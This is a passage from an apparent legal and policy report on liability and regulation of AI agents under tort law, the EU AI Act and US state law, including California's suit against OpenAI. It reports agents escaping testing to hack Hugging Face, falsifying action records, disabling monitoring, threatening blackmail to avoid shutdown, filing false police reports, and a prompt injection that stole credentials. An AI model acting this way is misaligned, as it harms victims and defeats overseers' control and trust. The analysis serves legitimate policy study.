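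Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and tells its users that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use.

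Suing for breach of contract may work better than suing under the CFAA. The data company hiQ won an appeal ruling that collecting public data from LinkedIn didn't violate the CFAA. LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, Ropes & Gray notes. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and the stranger on the gym waitlist had no contract with the man whose agent took away the booking.

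### When several agents cause the harm together

Suppose the contractor's records disappear without any single agent making a mistake. The start-up's agent moves possible duplicates into an archive for an employee to review. The storage company's agent deletes archived files after a week if space is short. A third company's backup agent updates its copy every night to match the storage, so it deletes the files too. Each agent does what its maker intended, and each practice is reasonable by itself.

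The contractor's best argument is that the bookkeeping firm should have tested the agents together. That argument could succeed if the firm had installed all three. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, focuses on systems in which no person chose the combination. A coordinating agent divides up a task and, as it works, selects specialist agents, often from other companies, to do the parts. The firm may not know which agents took part.

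Srinivasan argues that several doctrines fail when harm arises from agents handing tasks to one another. Product liability has rules for companies that assemble a product from other companies' components, but those rules were written for cases where someone picked the components in advance. An employer's liability for a worker depends on having authorised the worker's task, but no person authorised the handoffs. Courts can divide fault among several wrongdoers only with evidence of what each contributed, and agents often leave no record of what passed between them.

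Better records wouldn't be enough if nobody had done anything wrong. American courts can shift the burden of proof when several people were careless and the victim can't tell which of them caused the harm. They did so in a California case about two hunters who had both carelessly fired towards the same man. The makers of the storage and backup agents could show complete logs and still have a good defence if neither had been careless.

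AB 316 doesn't resolve this either. Srinivasan says it is unclear which of several companies loses the autonomy defence. The statute covers any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, so all of them probably lose it. Each could still present evidence that the others were at fault, and the contractor would have to answer three companies that know much more about their agents than it does.

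### Who pays if everyone was careful?

Herbosch believes that tort law can handle AI agents with targeted refinements. He argues that unpredictable causes and incomplete evidence are familiar problems, and that AI mostly resembles other products. He sees special difficulties mainly with very complex systems and with systems that produce large benefits for third parties. A company that pays for all the harm such a system causes, but earns only a small part of the benefit, may decide not to offer it.

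The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law can leave nobody liable for serious harm from AI, because a victim usually has to identify a specific reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. Developers don't yet know how to make models reliably behave as intended, so sometimes no such precaution exists. A developer could follow the industry's best practices and still release an agent that does great damage.

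The Hand formula shows how this can happen even with ordinary mistakes. If the yearly risk of losing the contractor's records were 1% instead of 5%, the expected loss would be $4,000, and the firm could reasonably decline to spend $10,000 to prevent it. But if 1,000 firms made the same decision, about ten clients a year would each lose $400,000, and none of them could recover the money by suing for negligence.

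Herbosch could fairly reply that negligence law has always left some accidents uncompensated, and that clients can buy insurance. That is a good answer for lost bookkeeping records, where the risk is modest and the client chose the firm. It is weaker when an agent harms a stranger who never agreed to deal with it, or when the damage is too large for anyone to insure. Herbosch also limits his article to AI that performs "specific, targeted tasks", which poorly describes the agents that companies sell in 2026.

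His view still seems right for many everyday cases. The contractor's main difficulties are proving what happened and recovering a purely financial loss, and legislators could fix both without rewriting tort law. Weil's concern applies most to dangerous behaviour that comes from the model itself. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that liability gaps remain, especially for model developers.

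How much warning the developer had could decide such a case. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it could point out that OpenAI staff had noticed agents reaching the internet about six weeks before the break-in. A negligence claim for the same damage would be much weaker if the failure were the first of its kind and the developer had tested carefully and seen nothing unusual.

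## What does European Union law require of agent makers?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies, and regulators can fine a company that neglects them even if its agent has done no damage.

But for most agents, few of the duties apply yet, and some never will. Suppose the start-up behind the booking agent sells it to a travel firm in Madrid. The start-up must design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI, avoid a short list of banned practices such as harmful manipulation, and take steps to help its staff understand AI. The Act doesn't require it to test whether the agent can tell San José from San Jose. The company that trained the model has far more duties under the Act.

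### One agent, two sets of rules

The AI Act doesn't define AI agents, but nearly all of them fit its definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model as one that competently performs many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products.

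An agent is usually an AI system that contains a general-purpose AI model, and the EU's AI Act has rules for both. The European Commission, the EU's executive, concludes in its guidance *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions of the two are enough to cover agents and that both sets of rules apply. The rules for systems follow EU product safety law. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers added the rules for models late in the negotiations. Both sets apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

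The Act uses "provider" for whoever makes the model and for whoever makes the system. In the booking example these are two companies, but OpenAI makes both the model and the system for ChatGPT Agent.

| Party | Role in the AI Act | Main duties | When they apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it | Since August 2025 |
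| Provider of one of the most advanced models | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Since August 2025 |
| Agent developer | Provider of an AI system | Tell people they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |
| Developer of a high-risk agent | Provider of a high-risk system | Also manage risks, document and register the system, make it accurate and robust, and design it for human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
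| Business using a high-risk agent | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the agent, monitor it and keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Companies that released a model before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The bans on certain practices have applied to everyone since February 2025.

The disclosure rule arguably protects the people an agent contacts as well as the people who use it. A European Commission (2026) press release lists both agents and chatbots as systems that interact with people. A customer who opens a booking agent presumably knows what it is, but a hotel clerk who receives an email from it may not.

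Model providers must give companies that build on their models a "good understanding" of what the models can and can't do. The start-up would like to know how often its model confuses places with the same name. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a provider could publish a few general warnings instead, and that the Act gives the start-up few ways to demand more. The start-up can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, but it would probably ship its product long before it got an answer.

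### When is an agent high-risk?

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to check that product. The second is if its maker intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

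Booking flights and paying suppliers are not on the list, so the booking agent and the bakery's invoice agent are outside the high-risk class regardless of how much money they handle or how closely anyone supervises them. An agent that ranks job applicants is on the list even if a manager reads every ranking. A provider in a listed area can still conclude that its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system.

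An agent's risk class depends on the use its maker intends, which is judged mostly from the maker's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. The maker of an agent that will attempt any office task might therefore be able to avoid the high-risk duties with one line in its terms of service.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the maker's material promotes those uses. For example, an office agent would be high-risk if the vendor's terms forbid using it for hiring but a video on the vendor's website shows it sorting CVs.

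This reading could cover many of the best-known agents, because their makers advertise them as able to do almost anything on a computer. More likely, the makers will write the same exclusions into every manual and advertisement. That would at least warn customers clearly, but they could still ignore the warning.

The guidelines still appeared to be in draft in early December 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

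In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay the high-risk duties. For the eight listed areas, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

Some agents will be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market before the cut-off date generally doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. This rule suits an X-ray machine better than an agent, whose developer may switch to a new model every few months and add tools every week. It's unclear which of these changes would count as significant.

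### When a customer changes what an agent is for

Suppose the office agent's vendor does say clearly in all its material that the agent is not for hiring, but the bakery uses it to rank job applicants anyway. Under Article 25 of the Act, the bakery has changed the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to write technical documentation for software it didn't build and can't inspect.

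Article 25(2) already required the original provider to cooperate with a company in this position, and the Omnibus specified what that cooperation includes. Where relevant, the original provider must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted access for testing.

The duty to cooperate does not apply, however, to an original provider that has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The office agent's vendor has done almost that to stay out of the high-risk class. If the Commission adopts its draft guidelines unchanged, makers of general-purpose agents will mostly either be high-risk providers themselves or owe no help to a customer who becomes one. The duty would matter mainly for narrower products, such as a scheduling agent whose maker never thought to rule out its use in hiring.

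This is fair to the bakery, which ignored a plain warning, but it leaves the job applicants worse off, because the company now responsible for the agent's safety knows the least about it.

The Omnibus also amended Article 25(4), which covers suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. People who publish free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A start-up could therefore require its model provider to sign such an agreement, but not the volunteer who wrote its open-source calendar connector.

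### What the compute thresholds count

The heaviest duties on model providers depend partly on how much computing was used to train the model. Article 51 presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A provider can try to rebut the presumption.

A company that modifies someone else's model may become a model provider too. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models set an indicative threshold, which is crossed when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

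Suppose the booking agent's model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the systemic-risk threshold. The threshold for anyone who modifies the model is a third of that, or 3 × 10^24. The start-up writes standing instructions and connects a flight search, a browser and a payment function. None of this trains the model, so the start-up adds no training operations and stays below both thresholds. Running the agent for a million customers wouldn't change that, because running a model doesn't train it further.

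Now suppose the start-up also trains the model on 50,000 past bookings, each about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that gives

6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^7) = 3 × 10^19 operations.

The start-up would have to repeat this training 100,000 times to reach the one-third threshold. If the start-up doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold for a model without systemic risk at a third of 10^23 operations, which is still about 1,100 times what the start-up used.

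A company can turn a text generator into an agent that spends money without affecting either number. Scaffolds running the same model also differ widely in what they accomplish, and training compute doesn't measure that difference. The thresholds are easier to defend as a way to find the few companies able to test and correct a model at its source. The start-up remains the provider of the system in any case.

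The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, so compute isn't the only test. According to its guidance on agents, the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The duties that follow from designation would fall on the model provider, even if a start-up's scaffold had revealed the danger.

### The Code of Practice on agents

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with more than a thousand participants. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

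A company that signs the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the AI Office can still find that the company did not comply. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code gives a company a presumption of conformity, but the Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory notes before the legal text) expressly rule this out for codes of practice.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

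- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which a model's behaviour escapes effective human oversight
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their own models might create.

Under the Code, a provider must test what its model can do with tools and a scaffold, not only how it answers questions. The tests must be open-ended enough to reveal abilities nobody was looking for. For example, a provider might have the model manage a company's customer requests for a week, change the conditions halfway through and watch for unwanted actions. The Code also lists features that can make a model more dangerous, such as an ability to evade oversight or collude with other AI systems.

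The provider then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, the provider has to restrict the model or hold it back until better safeguards are in place. It must also protect the model's parameters from theft and from the model itself, since a capable agent might copy them to an outside server.

These rules are demanding on testing but much looser on remedies. The provider chooses the safeguards it considers appropriate and explains its choice. For example, the Code mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents but doesn't require any of them. Gardhouse and colleagues also find no specific guidance on emergency stops. This flexibility lets providers adopt better methods as they appear, but it also lets them choose weak ones.

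### Do the high-risk duties suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents but argue that its duties were written for systems with narrower tasks and more predictable behaviour.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, which assumes there is a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, and no single allocation is correct. The article also requires consistent performance, but in practice that means checking whether the accuracy score stays stable, so this requirement has the same weakness.

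Whether their objection holds depends on the task. An agent that checks whether benefit applicants have attached the right documents has right answers, and its developer could measure and publish an error rate. Even then, the forthcoming technical standards give methods for measuring accuracy but set no minimum level.

Robustness, also in Article 15, fits agents better because it concerns whether a system keeps working as conditions change. But the Act describes it mainly as resilience to technical faults, achieved through backups and fail-safes. An agent can do harm without any technical fault. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran inside a simulated company and learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan, and a backup server would not have prevented the threat.

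Article 9 partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to keep identifying and managing risks for as long as the system is in use. However, it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore doubt that it covers unforeseen harm that arises from the agent's surroundings.

On misuse, Article 15 lists attacks such as tampering with training data and feeding a model inputs designed to cause mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this list a poor match for agents, but it may fit better than they suggest. In one of their examples, instructions hidden on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials, and such instructions are surely inputs designed to cause a mistake. Their criticism is more convincing for a hijacked AI financial adviser whose answers are each reasonable but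 gradually steer a customer towards a bad investment. A filter that examines each message separately would find nothing wrong.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand them, override them and stop them in a safe state. Four of the agents in the *AI Agent Index* can run autonomously but have no documented way to pause or stop them, so some makers would have to change their products to sell them for hiring or education. But stopping an agent halfway through sending rejection letters would not leave it in a safe state, because the letters already sent can't be taken back.

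The Act is also vague about what the business using the agent must do. The business has to appoint a competent person and follow the provider's instructions, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties don't clearly oblige it to set up the oversight measures the provider designed. A simple instruction, such as "approve every rejection before it goes out", probably does bind the business. The quality of those approvals is harder to regulate, given that most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command.

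The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, raises a similar problem of timing, because it can require a business to assess the risks to personal data before it starts using a system. A business can do this for software that always uses the same records, but it is much harder for an assistant that reads a person's bank statements in the morning and books a medical appointment in the afternoon, because the assistant could carry information from one task to the other.

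### Who checks, and with how many people?

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk and whether those systems comply with the Act. This is difficult even for a company acting in good faith. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't decide how to classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. An agent that trains a company's staff, for example, might or might not count as vocational education.

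The AI Office and national authorities divide enforcement between them. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also made the model. It would therefore oversee ChatGPT Agent. The booking start-up would answer to a national authority, while its model provider would answer to the AI Office. If a fault came from the combination of model and scaffold, each regulator would oversee only one of the two.

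Incident reporting has the same weakness. Providers of high-risk systems and of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents once they establish a causal link to their product. With an agent, the cause may lie in the model, a tool, the customer's settings or all of them together, so each company might reasonably wait for another to report.

The AI Act gives victims no right to sue, even when the regulator is slow to act. They have to use other laws, such as the revised Product Liability Directive. The Commission has withdrawn its separate proposal on AI liability.

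The AI Office had 125 staff across six units in late 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit alone. Low pay is part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues put technical salaries at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people, which might bring it to about 163.

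Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the AI Office with METR, which has 30 staff working almost entirely on the risks of agents. The comparison overstates the AI Office's disadvantage, because the office doesn't need to run every test itself. It can commission independent evaluations, including reviews of a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It has also invited bids from outside specialists to evaluate the safety and security of agents. It still needs enough experts to judge the quality of these evaluations.

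### The Commission's answer

The Commission maintains the existing rules are adequate. In its guidance on agents, it points to the broad definitions, the bans on manipulation, the disclosure rule and the Code's passages on autonomy and tools. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, repeated in October that the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the Commission's enforcement and said companies aren't doing enough to keep control of their models.

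The Commission is right about coverage. A law written only for agents would have had to define "agent", a term with no agreed definition, and companies would have argued about whether their products qualified. The broad definitions avoid that dispute, and the draft guidelines would close the most obvious loophole.

EU law requires much more of OpenAI than of the booking start-up. A company with a systemic-risk model has to test it as an agent, while a company that builds an ordinary agent on that model may have little to do beyond disclosure, even after 2028. The guidance describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary and leaves open the possibility of a further strategy.

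### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on models. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

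OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's hacking of three organisations during tests. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. It's unclear whether these requests were separate from the August ones. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, which would fit a general inquiry as well as one into these incidents.

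The AI Office may have trouble going further. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One obstacle is that the Act excludes testing before a product reaches the market. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model provider by early December.

OpenAI has also filed an incident report with the Commission about the German wiki that its agents used as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The agents took over the wiki in the spring, and Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI filed the report.

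## What do United States federal and state rules require?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. If the start-up behind the booking agent sells it to a travel firm in Miami, no general federal law requires the start-up to test the agent, register it or report its mistakes. The main AI safety laws come from California and New York, and they apply only to companies that train the largest models. The start-up's main duties are to avoid misleading its customers and to answer for any damage under the liability rules that apply to everyone.

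The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments, while members of Congress have proposed several laws on agents. The table shows the status of the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Force | Date | Who it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding once in effect | From 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models |
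| Consumer protection law | Binding | Long in force | Nearly every business |
| Executive order on AI-enabled hacking | Binds federal prosecutors | June 2026 | People who misuse agents |
| Pre-release testing agreements | Voluntary | May 2026 | Companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| White House accord | Voluntary | September 2026, first deadlines 31 December | Six companies |
| Federal standards for agents | Voluntary | Still in preparation | Any organisation |
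| AI AGENT Act | Proposed | Draft of June 2026 | Companies that offer agents |
| Great American AI Act | Proposed | June 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | July 2026 | Large developers of the most expensive models |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | September 2026 | Organisations that use agents, mainly federal contractors |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The start-up used about 3 × 10^19 operations to train its model on 50,000 past bookings, so the model would need over three million times as much computing to qualify. SB 53 counts only the computing a company itself uses, so renting a frontier model doesn't make the start-up a frontier developer.

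All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The report must include the model's intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Whistleblowers get extra protection, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

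The safety framework must address "catastrophic risk". The statutory text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The building contractor whose records the bookkeeping agent deleted lost $400,000, so a single incident would have to cause more than 2,500 such losses to exceed $1 billion.

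Some parts of SB 53 suit AI agents. It covers cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. It also covers a model's development and its use inside the company. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to tests before release, but SB 53 clearly covers how a company handles risk at that stage.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the model used it to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, it happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows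 a materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was physically injured, and the known damage seems far below $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closer to applying, since METR found that some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI could still argue that the falsification didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

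A later disclosure seems a better fit. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI said agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so during ordinary work, OpenAI couldn't rely on the exception for tests.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and the amendments bring the act close to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

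New York's original bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. The final version drops the cost test and copies California's two tiers of developer, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The law firm Davis Polk says developers will have to file disclosures with the state as well as publish risk documents and report incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

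Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The power to make rules may matter more. New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, can write and enforce detailed rules under the Act. It might be able to ask, without waiting for the legislature, for better evidence about how a model behaves as an agent. But those rules would apply only to frontier developers, so they wouldn't cover a New York start-up that rents its model.

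### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law does apply to the start-up. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

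Suppose the start-up advertises that its agent always asks before paying, but the agent buys fares under $500 without asking. The FTC could call the advertisement deceptive without deciding whether the product is an AI agent or measuring its autonomy. If the start-up had made no such promise, the FTC would have to argue that the design was unfair, which is harder when customers could have turned on an approval step.

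Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended this approach at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm named the FTC's ban and state tort law as possible bases for holding AI companies accountable. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. Instead, it obtains an order against the practice and can seek penalties if the company disobeys it.

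State officials have acted first on AI agents. In an August letter to OpenAI about Hugging Face, state attorneys general wrote that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). California then took the company to court.

### What California must prove against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. The complaint's title cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Neither law was written for AI, and both could apply to a company below SB 53's thresholds.

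The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. For the claim about misleading statements, California must show that OpenAI made statements likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular customer relied on them or lost money. OpenAI had publicly described secure test environments and close monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of failing to build the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, calls for.

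This looks like the easier claim to prove, because the court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. OpenAI's account of the weeks before the break-in contains some of the evidence. Much will depend on the wording, because a company that promised to work towards better monitoring promised less than one that said it already had it.

Public nuisance is a more ambitious claim, usually illustrated by blocked roads and polluted air. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), a model jury instruction, quotes a ruling that requires proof that the defendant knowingly created or helped create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. The harm must be serious enough to outweigh the social value of the defendant's conduct, and that conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing it.

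The ruling came from a lead paint case in which a trial court had ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion towards removing the paint from homes in ten counties. On appeal, the judges held that something can be a public nuisance even if no statute or regulation prohibits it, according to Justia's summary of *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017). That helps California, since no statute specifically required OpenAI to isolate its agents. The judges also cut the award because the state hadn't shown that the companies caused the problem in houses built after 1950.

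California's first difficulty is showing harm to the public. Lead paint was in homes across ten counties, whereas the July attack mainly hurt Hugging Face. In its complaint, California therefore cites other attacks and argues that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything connected to the internet. Courts have sometimes treated a fire hazard as a public nuisance before anything burned. But a judge can assess a fire hazard more easily than the risk that OpenAI's next test will go wrong, especially if the company has since tightened its controls.

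The state must also prove what OpenAI knew. *Public Nuisance* (2018), an article on the law firm Jones Day's website, reads an earlier lead paint ruling as requiring actual knowledge of the hazard and conduct much worse than selling a defective product. The article sides with companies facing such claims, but the ruling it quotes supports this reading. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would be strong evidence of knowledge, while missing them would suggest carelessness.

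Carelessness could still be enough to establish some kinds of nuisance. If a nuisance claim relies on the same facts as a negligence claim, it succeeds or fails with the negligence claim. The messages that OpenAI staff noticed in late May, and the outage on 4 July, would then be central. OpenAI can argue that the public benefits from testing models for dangerous abilities. California can answer that the tests would have been just as useful in a properly isolated environment.

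An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it could weaken OpenAI's legal defence, because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee.

California wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up the profits from them. It also seeks up to $2,500 for each violation, from each defendant, as Headwaters Wire reports. The total depends on how the court counts:

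- 80 losses of control × $2,500 = $200,000
- 17,600 actions during the attack × $2,500 = $44 million

The count could be higher still if the court treated each misled customer as a separate violation. The court also has discretion over the amount of each penalty. None of this money would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own case.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. This partly answers the question from Rep. Casar's office about how often such events happen, but the figure covers only testing, and another company might count losses of control differently. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

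Four nonprofits filed a similar complaint that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order rather than compensation. It cites other incidents, including a false report that an agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits can sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

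### From the June order to the December deadlines

Federal action in 2026 began with voluntary testing. In May, companies including Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The examiners look for national security risks, such as help with cyber attacks, and don't check whether a booking agent spends its customers' money properly.

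In a June order, the president told the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking. Baker McKenzie notes that this includes using AI agents to gain unlawful access to data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order sets priorities for prosecuting existing crimes and doesn't give developers any safety duties. It is useful against a criminal who sends an agent to steal passwords, but much less so against someone whose agent breaks into a system unasked, because the main hacking law requires intent.

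President Trump announced a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Roll Call reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that no court will enforce it as law. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", but the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the legal definition did not change.

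Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to lead federal work on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chair of the FTC would head it. The FTC's chair therefore helps run a voluntary programme while leading an agency that can sue companies.

On 9 October the Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate late notification. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, links the warning to a disclosure by Anthropic, whose models had given police a false tip during tests. A warning can't create a legal duty to report or a penalty for silence, but a company might still comply to avoid prosecutors' attention or stay on good terms with the government.

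The accord had contained four commitments without dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
| --- | --- |
| Set up an in-house team to check how safe its models are | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
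| Say which technical safety controls it plans, and when | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

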